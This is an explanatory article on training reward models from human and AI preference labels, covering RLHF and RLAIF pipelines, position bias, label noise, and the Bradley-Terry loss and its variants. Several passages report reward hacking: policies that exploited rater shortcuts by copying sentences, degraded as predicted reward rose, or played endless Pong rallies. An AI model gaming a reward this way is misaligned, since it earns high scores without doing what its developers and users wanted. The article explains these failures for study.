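# AI feedback as a source of preference labels for reward models, and the Bradley-Terry objective used to train them

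## Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward model is a learned function that takes an output, such as a chat assistant's answer or a camera image of a robot, and returns one number for how good it is. Developers usually train it on comparisons. A labeller picks the better of two outputs, and the reward model learns to give that output the higher number. At first the labellers were people, and the method was named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since 2022, language models have also labelled pairs, and this version is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

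Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The model or agent being trained, called the policy, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more likely. For a robot, the actions are movements, and the rewards add up over many steps. For a language model, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the situation and the whole answer as the action, so each answer receives one reward.

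In a video game, the reward can be the score, but most tasks people want a machine to do have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Someone would have to write a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to give a high reward when the egg is scrambled well. A formula that only roughly captures the goal tends to produce reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

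### Why labellers compare

People who can't write a formula for a well-scrambled egg can still recognise one. Some early projects asked people to score outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to rate text from 1 to 10, but later abandoned ratings. Two good labellers would often use the scale differently. When many ratings fell around 7 and 8, a careless labeller could pass the quality checks by guessing in that range. Scores also drifted during training because labellers adjusted to the changing policy's outputs. Labellers can instead choose the better of two texts, which doesn't require a scale.

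Christiano and colleagues likewise found that people gave consistent comparisons of video clips much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested whether a reward model learns as well from comparisons as from scores, using a program that knew the true reward to supply both. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the scores were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

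Comparing answers is also easier than writing them. Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, a course lecture on preference data, that both people and models can tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. If that holds, a model can usefully label answers that are better than it could write itself.

A comparison carries less information than an accurate score would, because it doesn't show how large the difference was or whether both outputs were bad. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, estimates scores from many comparisons by assuming that the probability that output A is preferred to output B depends only on the difference between their scores.

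### The pipeline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, and their procedure is still the textbook one. They started with a policy already trained to imitate human-written summaries.

They then collected pairs. For each post they took summaries from several sources, among them the current policy, the starting policy and the person who wrote the post. In one post a man of twenty asks for advice about his first ever date. He will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. He adds that he had a girlfriend for three years but that they never went on actual dates. Two of the summaries make a convenient small example:

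- Summary A, from a model trained on human feedback, begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach" and asks for tips.
- Summary B, by the man himself, begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified" and asks what to bring and do.

Next, a labeller reads the post and picks A or B. A hard label is 1 for A or 0 for B, while a soft label is a probability, such as 0.7 for A. Christiano and colleagues also let people declare a tie, which they recorded as half a win for each side. They dropped pairs that people felt unable to compare.

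The third step is to fit the reward model. Researchers take a language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train it until the preferred summary in each pair tends to score higher than the other. The reward model can then score summaries that nobody has labelled, so the method needs far fewer labels. Ziegler and colleagues had at most 60,000 human labels, while training the policy took two million scored outputs.

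Last comes the policy. It writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards what scored well. If the algorithm maximises the score and nothing else, the policy wanders into kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training, where its scores mean little. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for drifting from its starting point. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, the reward used in training becomes

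$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives to the output, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the starting policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the difference in square brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training therefore aims at

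$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Ziegler and colleagues scaled their reward model so that its scores on the starting model's outputs had a standard deviation of 1, and they set the penalty coefficient $\beta$ to 0.1 for news summaries. If the policy made a summary a hundred times as likely as the starting model did, the penalty was $0.1 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.46. The summary therefore had to score almost half a standard deviation higher to offset the penalty.

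The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If two summaries start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.5, the higher-scoring one ends up about 150 times as likely as the other with $\beta = 0.1$, but only about 1.6 times as likely with $\beta = 1$. Choosing a small $\beta$ therefore means placing a lot of trust in the reward model.

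According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's outputs varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it from a model rewarded for cheerful prose, the output collapsed into strings like "easily easily easily!". The penalty helps keep text fluent, but it doesn't correct a wrong reward. Ziegler and colleagues found this by accident when a coding bug reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Overnight, the model learned to write fluent text of the kind labellers had been told to rate lowest.

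Optimising a policy too far against a reward model can make its outputs worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation policies with weaker and weaker penalties for diverging from the starting model, then had people judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even as their predicted quality kept rising. Under the weakest penalties, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

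Another safeguard is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore ran the agent's play, the labelling and the reward fitting at the same time. When they trained an agent on the table-tennis game Pong using only comparisons from the beginning of training, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves.

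### When a model does the labelling

The human labels in that 2017 work took little time to collect by later standards. People compared clips of one or two seconds and needed three to five seconds for each pair. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour. Text takes longer to read and judge. Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation labels took thousands of labeller hours, plus the time researchers spent instructing and checking the labellers.

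In 2022 Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a chat assistant with a reward model that had learned partly from a language model's choices between responses. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, credit them with the first use of AI feedback in this sense. Only the second step of the pipeline changes, with a language model instead of a person choosing the preferred response.

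The labelling model needs no special training. Lee and colleagues used a prompt with up to four parts. A preamble describes the task and may explain what makes a summary good. Some worked examples may follow, each with a pair of summaries and its correct label. The next part is the material to judge, here the post about the beach date with A as summary 1 and B as summary 2. The prompt ends with a phrase such as "Preferred Response=", so that the natural next word is the answer. In a variant, the model is first asked to explain which summary is better and why, and its explanation is then pasted into a second prompt that asks for the verdict.

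Researchers can turn the model's verdict into a label in two ways. They can have the model write a reply, such as "The first response is better", and extract a hard label from the text. Or they can take the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token (the unit of text that a language model predicts) and rescale them to sum to one, which gives a soft label. Lee and colleagues used soft labels because they also record the model's confidence.

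Position bias is a labeller's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. *HRLAIF* (2024), a paper on AI feedback for open-ended chat, treats it as an established finding that swapping two responses can change a language model's choice between them. The common remedy is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time, and average the two results.

If the labelling model favours whichever response comes first, it might give A a probability of 0.92 when A comes first and 0.48 when A comes second. A hard label from the second order alone would pick B, but the average is 0.70 for A. A labeller that responded only to position would give A something like 0.9 and then 0.1, and the average of 0.5 would correctly show no preference. Averaging therefore stops the order of presentation from deciding the winner, though it doubles the number of queries. It does not improve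 the labeller's judgement, and a strong bias still pulls the label towards 0.5.

### Two standards for a good label

AI labellers are usually judged by labeller agreement, the share of pairs on which they pick the same winner as a human label. Lee and colleagues compute it by turning each soft label into a hard one and counting matches. Agreement with human labels is a different standard from correctness on the task, so a labeller can do well on one and poorly on the other.

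In the beach example, Stiennon and colleagues aimed for a summary that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can read nothing else. Summary B could leave such a reader thinking that a three-year relationship has just ended, or that the date is with the same girlfriend. Summary A would not mislead the reader in either way. A hurried human rater might still choose B, perhaps because "terrified" is vivid. If an AI labeller were scored on agreement with that rater, it would lose a point for choosing A, even if it did so because it had read the summaries more carefully.

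In 2019, raters preferred summaries from Ziegler and colleagues' model to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source. The researchers suspected that raters were using copying as a shortcut, since copied sentences are usually accurate and copying is quick to check. They concluded that the raters had evaluated something different from the quality they wanted the model to learn. An AI labeller that agreed perfectly with those raters would have passed on the same shortcut.

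The agreement figures from that project are consistent with this diagnosis. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two hired labellers 46%, and a researcher and a labeller 38%, compared with 25% by chance. The 38% figure has a margin of error of five points, so the gap between labellers and researchers is only suggestive. For the 2020 work, the team trained its labellers closely and kept checking them. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. These figures are a useful baseline for AI labellers, since even careful people who share a definition of quality disagree on about a quarter of summary pairs. Average agreement can also hide differences between types of prompt. *HRLAIF* reports strong agreement between AI and human labels on some categories of prompt and marked weaknesses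 on others.

How much the second standard can be used depends on the task. There is no right answer to which of two poems is better, so human preference is nearly the only evidence. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or whether a reply is in lower case, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, describes preference pairs built from such checks without a labeller. Developers now often use the check itself as the reward. Lambert lists this as a separate stage of training, with preference labels used to shape style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

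In games and simulated robotics, researchers can hide the true reward from the agent and use it to grade the labels directly. Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with those of an artificial labeller that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of artificial labels, or slightly worse. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, human labels did clearly better, though only in a single training run. The instructions had asked people to favour clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to help it learn to walk.

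## The Bradley-Terry training objective

Human and AI labels usually go through the same formula on their way to becoming a reward. The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a positive number, its strength. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the strengths of A and B, a judge prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an item three times as strong as its rival has a three in four chance of winning a comparison. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula to a 1928 paper on chess by Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, and Elo chess ratings are closely related to it.

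The Bradley-Terry formula can estimate chess players' strengths from their results because they play repeatedly. It needs some adapting for a reward model, which has to score texts that nobody has compared with anything.

### From strengths to a loss

Strengths must be positive, but a neural network can output any number. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ removes the restriction, and $r$ becomes the reward. The formula turns into

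$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two rewards counts. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Going the other way, a probability $P$ corresponds to a gap of $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, which statisticians call the log-odds.

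*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which people's choices would follow this curve. Each output has a fixed true value. A rater perceives that value plus a personal bias and always picks the output that seems better. If the difference between the two biases varies across raters according to a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails), the share of raters who pick A is exactly $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is a model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar results in practice.

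The assumption that the biases are random matters more. Raters with different tastes might come close to meeting it, since one person's preference for long answers can offset another's preference for short ones. When a single language model labels the whole dataset, the same biases affect every pair, so they don't offset each other.

To train a network, let $y$ be the label for a pair: 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B. Let $\Delta = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$ be the gap between the network's scores for the two outputs on prompt $x$. The network gives the observed label a probability of $\sigma(\Delta)^{y}\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))^{1-y}$. Training looks for the parameters that make all the labels together as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the negative logarithm of that expression, averaged over the pairs. Since $1-\sigma(\Delta) = \sigma(-\Delta)$, the loss for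 one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,y\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-y)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for binary classifiers, applied to the difference between two scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. When every label is hard, we can always call the winner A, and the loss reduces to the form that most papers print, $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$. The longer form also accepts any $y$ between 0 and 1, so it works with soft labels.

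The gradient is simple. The derivative of $\log\sigma(\Delta)$ is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$ and the derivative of $\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ is $-\sigma(\Delta)$, so

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\Delta} = -y\,(1-\sigma(\Delta)) + (1-y)\,\sigma(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta) - y.$$

The gradient is the predicted probability minus the label. If the network gives A too low a probability, the gradient is negative and a training step raises A's score and lowers B's. The adjustment is proportional to the error, so pairs that the network already predicts well have little effect.

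### What comparisons leave open

If the network adds 5 to its score for every answer to one prompt, the gaps between those scores stay the same, so the loss does too. The labels therefore don't constrain the overall level of the scores for a prompt.

Statisticians who rank players have the same problem and solve it by convention. For instance, *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) requires the strengths to sum to one. Reward models generally have no such convention, so a single score can't be interpreted without others to compare it with. The best Bradley-Terry reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) produced scores between −33.50 and 2.65 on a common benchmark.

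The Bradley-Terry objective leaves the overall level of the scores for each prompt undetermined. This does little harm when training a policy, because rescaling the best policy's probabilities to sum to one cancels any constant added to the scores of all answers to a prompt. It matters more when filtering a large dataset for good answers, because that requires comparing scores across prompts.

Labels that compare answers to different prompts would determine each prompt's reward level relative to the others. Sun and colleagues found that reward models trained on such labels did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs, especially when the two answers to a prompt were usually similar. The labels in their experiments came from existing reward models, which can score any answer to any prompt. A person or a language model would have to judge whether a decent answer to a tax question is better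 than a decent haiku, and the experiments don't show how well either would do this.

Reward modelling also differs from chess in how rarely each item is compared. Sun and colleagues contrast it with a public leaderboard of 130 chatbots, for which people had made more than 1.7 million comparisons. Each chatbot had taken part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each output appears in one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate strength for every output.

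The network avoids this problem by computing the score from the text. If vague summaries keep losing comparisons, the scores of all vague summaries fall, including those outside the dataset. Sun and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons the estimated gaps approach the true ones. The proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that similar texts have similar rewards.

### One pair, worked through

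Suppose an AI labeller compares the two summaries of the post about the beach date, and gives summary A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first in the prompt and 0.60 when A comes second. The average is a soft label of 0.70.

At the start of training, the network might score the two summaries equally. It then predicts 0.50, the loss is $\ln 2 = 0.693$, and the gradient on the gap is $0.50 - 0.70 = -0.20$. Training widens the gap in A's favour until it reaches $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, where the prediction is 0.70. If the gap grows beyond that, the gradient becomes positive and training narrows it.

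| Gap (A minus B) | Predicted probability of A | Loss, soft label 0.70 | Gradient, soft label | Loss, hard label for A | Gradient, hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | −0.20 | 0.693 | −0.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.357 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.727 | 0.18 | 0.127 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.218 | 0.28 | 0.018 | −0.02 |

The loss is 0.611 even at the best reward gap, because the label is uncertain. A reward model trained on soft labels may therefore fit them perfectly even if its loss stalls around 0.6.

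The simple average of 0.80 and 0.60 slightly understates the gap between the summaries if position bias adds a fixed amount to the labeller's log-odds for whichever summary comes first. The two log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so the true gap would be their midpoint, 0.90, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71. The simple average of 0.70 gives a gap of 0.85. The error grows with the bias. A labeller that gives 0.92 in one order and 0.48 in the other also averages 0.70, but the midpoint of its log-odds is 1.18. In both cases, the simple average still favours the right summary.

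Soft labels near 0 or 1 need more care because a small change in the label causes a large change in the best reward gap. Moving a label from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the best gap from 3.89 to 4.60, about the same increase as moving it from 0.50 to 0.67. This is because the slope of the sigmoid is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 at 0.5 but only about 0.01 at 0.99. An overconfident labeller can therefore change the rewards a lot without changing which response is preferred. One precaution is to clamp the labels to a range near 0.5, as Bai and colleagues did with some of theirs.

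### Hard labels and ties

If the labeller simply answers "A", the last two columns of the table apply. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$, which keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches zero, so no finite gap minimizes it. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for the estimated strengths to stay finite, due to Lester Ford in 1957. However the items are divided into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten something in the other. A single vote between two summaries doesn't meet this condition, because the losing summary has beaten nothing.

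In practice the gap stays finite, mainly because the network can't adjust one pair in isolation. Suppose there are a hundred pairs like this one, each with a faithful summary and a vivid but misleading one, and the hard labels favour the faithful summary in 70 of them. If the network doesn't distinguish between these pairs, it has to give them all about the same gap. The 70 labels favouring the faithful summary increase the gap and the other 30 reduce it, so it settles at 0.85. A large set of hard labels can therefore have the same effect as soft labels.

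The gap between the rewards for two responses keeps growing during training if the labels on similar pairs all agree, or if the network is large enough to memorise each pair separately. Its size then depends on the learning rate, any penalty on large weights and the number of passes through the data. Lambert says the most common practice is a single pass, to avoid overfitting. A gap learned from hard labels therefore depends partly on how consistent the labels were and partly on when training stopped.

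A language model can supply a preference probability straight away, whereas estimating from votes that 70% of people prefer A, with a standard error of five percentage points, takes about 84 votes. But the model's probability is its own confidence, which may be far from the share of people who agree. If 60% of readers would choose A and the labeller's probability is 0.95, the reward model learns a reward gap of 2.94, while the readers' choices imply a gap of 0.41.

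Ties need an extra rule, because in the basic model the two probabilities sum to one and leave no room for a draw. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* points to extensions from 1967 and 1970 that give ties a probability of their own. Reward-model training can use a shortcut, which is to score a tie as the square root of the product of the two win probabilities. The loss for a tie is then

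$$-\log\sqrt{\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)} = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is the ordinary loss with $y = 0.5$. It is also what Christiano and colleagues got by counting a tie as half a win for each side. (The three "probabilities" now sum to more than one, so this is a convenient way to score ties and not a proper model of when they happen.) The gradient is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.5$, which pulls the two scores together.

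If a tied pair is discarded instead, it has no effect on the scores. Wang and colleagues required their human annotators to choose a side unless both responses were hopeless, then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero. They considered these labels low-confidence and a possible source of noise. Dropping them is sensible if the near-zero averages came from disagreement, but it also loses the information that some pairs of responses are about equally good.

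### Random errors and consistent tastes

Labellers make mistakes, and the formula shows how much damage different mistakes do. Start with carelessness. Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels flip at random, regardless of the pair. A response that should win with probability $P$ now wins with probability

$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P.$$

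With 20% of labels flipped, a preference probability of 0.90 becomes $0.20 + 0.60\times0.90 = 0.74$, and the reward gap that fits it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. The better response still wins more often than not, as it would at any flip rate below one half. But the flips shrink the difference between the two responses' win rates to 0.6 of its former size, so for closely matched pairs, identifying the better response with the same certainty takes roughly $1/0.6^2$, or 2.8, times as many labels.

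Random label flips shrink large reward gaps, such as that between a good answer and a terrible one, by a greater proportion than small gaps, such as that between two decent answers. With 20% of labels flipped, no response can be expected to win more than 80% of the time, so the gap that best fits the labels can't exceed 1.39 for any pair. A true gap of 0.41 keeps 59% of its size, while a gap of 4.60 keeps only 29%.

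A labeller may also make random errors because they judge quality imprecisely rather than carelessly, and these errors fall mostly on close pairs. Sun and colleagues model this by letting the labeller choose correctly with probability $\sigma(b\,|\Delta|)$, where a smaller $b$ means a less able labeller. This kind of error harms the reward model less than carelessness does, because it multiplies every gap by the same $b$ and so preserves their proportions. In simulations of this type, Sun and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry training did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Above that, a simple classifier that predicts whether an output won, without looking at its opponent, did better.

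A consistent taste behaves differently. Suppose a labeller judges quality perfectly but also likes length, so that each extra word adds 0.01 to the log-odds of preferring an answer. If one answer is better than another by 0.5 in log-odds but 100 words shorter, the labeller's log-odds for the better answer are $0.5 - 1.0 = -0.5$, so it has only a 38% chance of being preferred.

The labels fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with a reward of

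$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + 0.01 \times \text{words}(y).$$

The second term can't be recognized as a mistake from the data alone, and more labels from the same source only make its estimate more precise. Testing the reward model on held-out pairs doesn't expose it either if the same labeller judged those pairs, because a reward model that reproduces the labeller's preferences will score very well. Correcting it requires information from another source, such as human comparisons or a measured length effect that can be subtracted.

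Swapping the order of presentation works against position bias, but no swap can take the extra words out of the longer answer.

Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model, trained on human labels, with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data appears to have included pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-4. Their model scored within 2.2 percentage points of Skywork's on three sets of test pairs labelled by people, but between 10.8 and 19.2 points lower on three sets labelled by GPT-4. They suggest that Skywork's model had learned to imitate GPT-4's judgements. The two models also differed in base model and other training data, so the comparison can't establish the cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if a reward model learns its labeller's preferences and is then tested on labels from the same source.

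### Why the size of the gaps matters

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank outputs correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would be enough. They point out that in basic classification, people care more about predicting the right class than the right probability. They tested their reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers (500 in their case) and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The argument holds for this use, because an increasing transformation doesn't change which answer scores highest.

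Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. Suppose three answers start out equally likely, their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 1. The best policy gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the top reward rises from 2 to 10, the order stays the same, but the best policy now produces the top answer more than 99.9% of the time.

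Under this penalty, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so errors in the gap $\Delta$ directly affect the policy. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the two answers start out equally likely. For the pair whose gap fell from 2.20 to 1.05 because of random flips, the flipped labels make the better answer about 8 times as likely as the other, instead of the 81 times that clean labels would have produced.

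Random flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, so no single setting of $\beta$ restores the original policy. If every gap had shrunk by the same factor, a smaller $\beta$ would compensate, and rescaling the scores to a standard deviation of 1, as Ziegler and colleagues do, would also help. Training too long on hard labels can instead widen the gaps, which moves the policy further from its starting point than the nominal $\beta$ would suggest.

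A consistent preference grows in the same way. The labeller's preference for longer answers is mild in any single label, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it makes an answer about 22,000 times as likely as one that is 100 words shorter, when the two are equally good and were initially equally likely.

### Preferences that go in circles

The Bradley-Terry model assigns each output a single score, which implies a ranking, but some sets of preferences don't fit any ranking. For example, a labeller might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.7. This could happen if A and B differ mostly in accuracy, B and C in tone, and C and A in length, and the labeller judges each pair by its most noticeable difference.

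The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score. At equal scores the network predicts 0.50 for each pair, so the gradient on each gap is −0.20. A's wins against B push its score up as much as its losses to C push it down, and the same is true of B and C, so the total gradient on each score is zero. Because the loss is convex in the scores, this is its minimum. The loss there is 0.693 per pair, while a model free to choose each probability separately could reach 0.611. The reward model scores the three answers as equally good, so its scores don't reflect the labeller's fairly firm preferences.

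Hamilton and colleagues give the exact property that rules out such a pattern. Under the Bradley-Terry model, going round a cycle in one direction must be as probable as going round in the other:

$$P(A \succ B)\,P(B \succ C)\,P(C \succ A) = P(B \succ A)\,P(C \succ B)\,P(A \succ C).$$

In the example, the left side is $0.7^3 = 0.343$ and the right side is $0.3^3 = 0.027$. Under the model, occasional cycles can arise by chance, but cycles in one direction can't be consistently more common than cycles in the other.

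Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, offer a replacement called the general preference model, which gives each output a list of numbers in place of a single one. In the smallest version, A gets $(a_1, a_2)$, B gets $(b_1, b_2)$, and the log-odds of preferring A are

$$s(A \succ B) = a_1 b_2 - a_2 b_1.$$

Swapping A and B flips the sign, as it should. If the second number is 1 for every output, the expression becomes $a_1 - b_1$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Otherwise, one can picture each output as an arrow in the plane. Three arrows of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart, give $s = 0.87$ between each arrow and the next around the circle. This corresponds to a probability of 0.70, which closely matches the example. Longer lists of numbers can represent more complicated patterns.

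Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, a collection of chat responses with AI ratings on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The general preference model predicted all of them correctly. Because the researchers constructed the cycles deliberately, the test shows what each model can represent rather than how often real labels are cyclic.

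The general model also outperformed a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. With a two-billion-parameter base model, the best version scored 82.3% against 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an eight-billion-parameter base model, the scores were closer, at 91.9% and 90.6%. Cycles can't directly explain these gains, because the benchmark tests each pair of responses separately.

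Zhang and colleagues trained a chat model against either a Bradley-Terry model or a general preference model, using two model sizes and two training algorithms, and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. After three rounds, the policies trained against the general preference model had higher raw win rates in all four comparisons. They also wrote longer answers, and when the win rates were adjusted for the judge's preference for length, the Bradley-Terry policies had higher win rates in all four.

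When preferences are circular, no response is best, so it is unclear what a policy should aim for. Zhang and colleagues reward a response by its average log-odds of being preferred to other responses from the current policy. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the three are equally common, each averages zero, just as under Bradley-Terry. If the policy drifts towards A, C starts to earn more, so the reward changes with the policy. This may describe circular preferences fairly, but it gives up the convenience of a fixed score, which is much of the reason for training a reward model.

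### Rankings and ratings

Labellers can also put several outputs in order at once. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all $K$ outputs, then the best of those left, and so on. If $r_1$ is the reward of the output ranked first, $r_2$ that of the second, and so on down, the probability of the whole ranking is

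$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_j}}.$$

With two outputs, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With three outputs whose rewards are 0.85, 0 and −1, the first is chosen from all three with probability 0.63, and the second is then chosen over the third with probability 0.73. The probability of the ranking is the product, 0.46. The training loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability.

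The formula assumes that the odds between two outputs don't depend on which other outputs are available, a principle that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. This assumption fails when some outputs are nearly identical. If A and B are evenly matched, each comes first half the time. If a duplicate of A is then added, the formula gives each of the three a one-third chance of coming first, although half of the labellers may still like B best. This can happen with reward models because policies often produce several almost identical answers to the same prompt.

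Many developers split a ranking into pairs instead. Lambert writes that labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT project ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Those pairs overlap heavily, and mixing them into the dataset as if they were independent made the reward model overfit. OpenAI kept all pairs from a prompt in one batch and averaged their losses, so a prompt with nine answers counted no more than a prompt with four.

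Reward models can also be trained on ratings instead of pairs. The labeller scores each output, and the network learns to predict the score by ordinary regression, minimising the squared error. Ziegler and colleagues had trouble with ratings, but that doesn't show which method works better when both have good data. Wang and colleagues set out to test this with a matched dataset, so that models could be trained by either method on the same responses. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other.

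The annotators often disagreed. Their raw preferences had an agreement score of 0.489, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs where even those were far apart. These steps and removing the near-ties raised agreement to 0.878 and left 6,766 pairs for training. The results therefore apply to a small, unusually clean dataset.

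They trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model in several ways. Besides the regular Bradley-Terry loss, they tried two versions that use the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the winner's score minus the loser's. The margin version, which Meta introduced for its Llama 2 models, treats a gap as small until it exceeds $m$. The scaled version has the same effect as repeating a strong preference two or three times in the dataset, which can change which kind of answer scores higher. If A-like answers beat B-like answers slightly in seven pairs and lose badly in three, the regular loss is minimised at a gap of $\ln(7/3) = 0.85$ in favour of A. If the scaled loss counts each strong preference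 three times, the tally becomes 7 against 9 and the minimum moves to −0.25, in favour of B.

| Training method | RewardBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Regular Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then scaled Bradley-Terry | 93.7 |

Regression and scaled Bradley-Terry performed about equally well, since a 0.3-point difference on about 3,000 test pairs is well within chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information annotators gave, including the strength of their preferences. The two kinds of label seem to complement each other, since training on ratings and then on comparisons did better than either alone. Extrapolating the weights further in the direction they moved during the second stage brought the score to 94.1%.

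When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still agreed on a favourite in 45.5% of cases. If preference labels were computed by subtracting one rating from the other, all of these pairs would be ties. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models trained on labels made this way were noticeably worse than models trained on direct comparisons.

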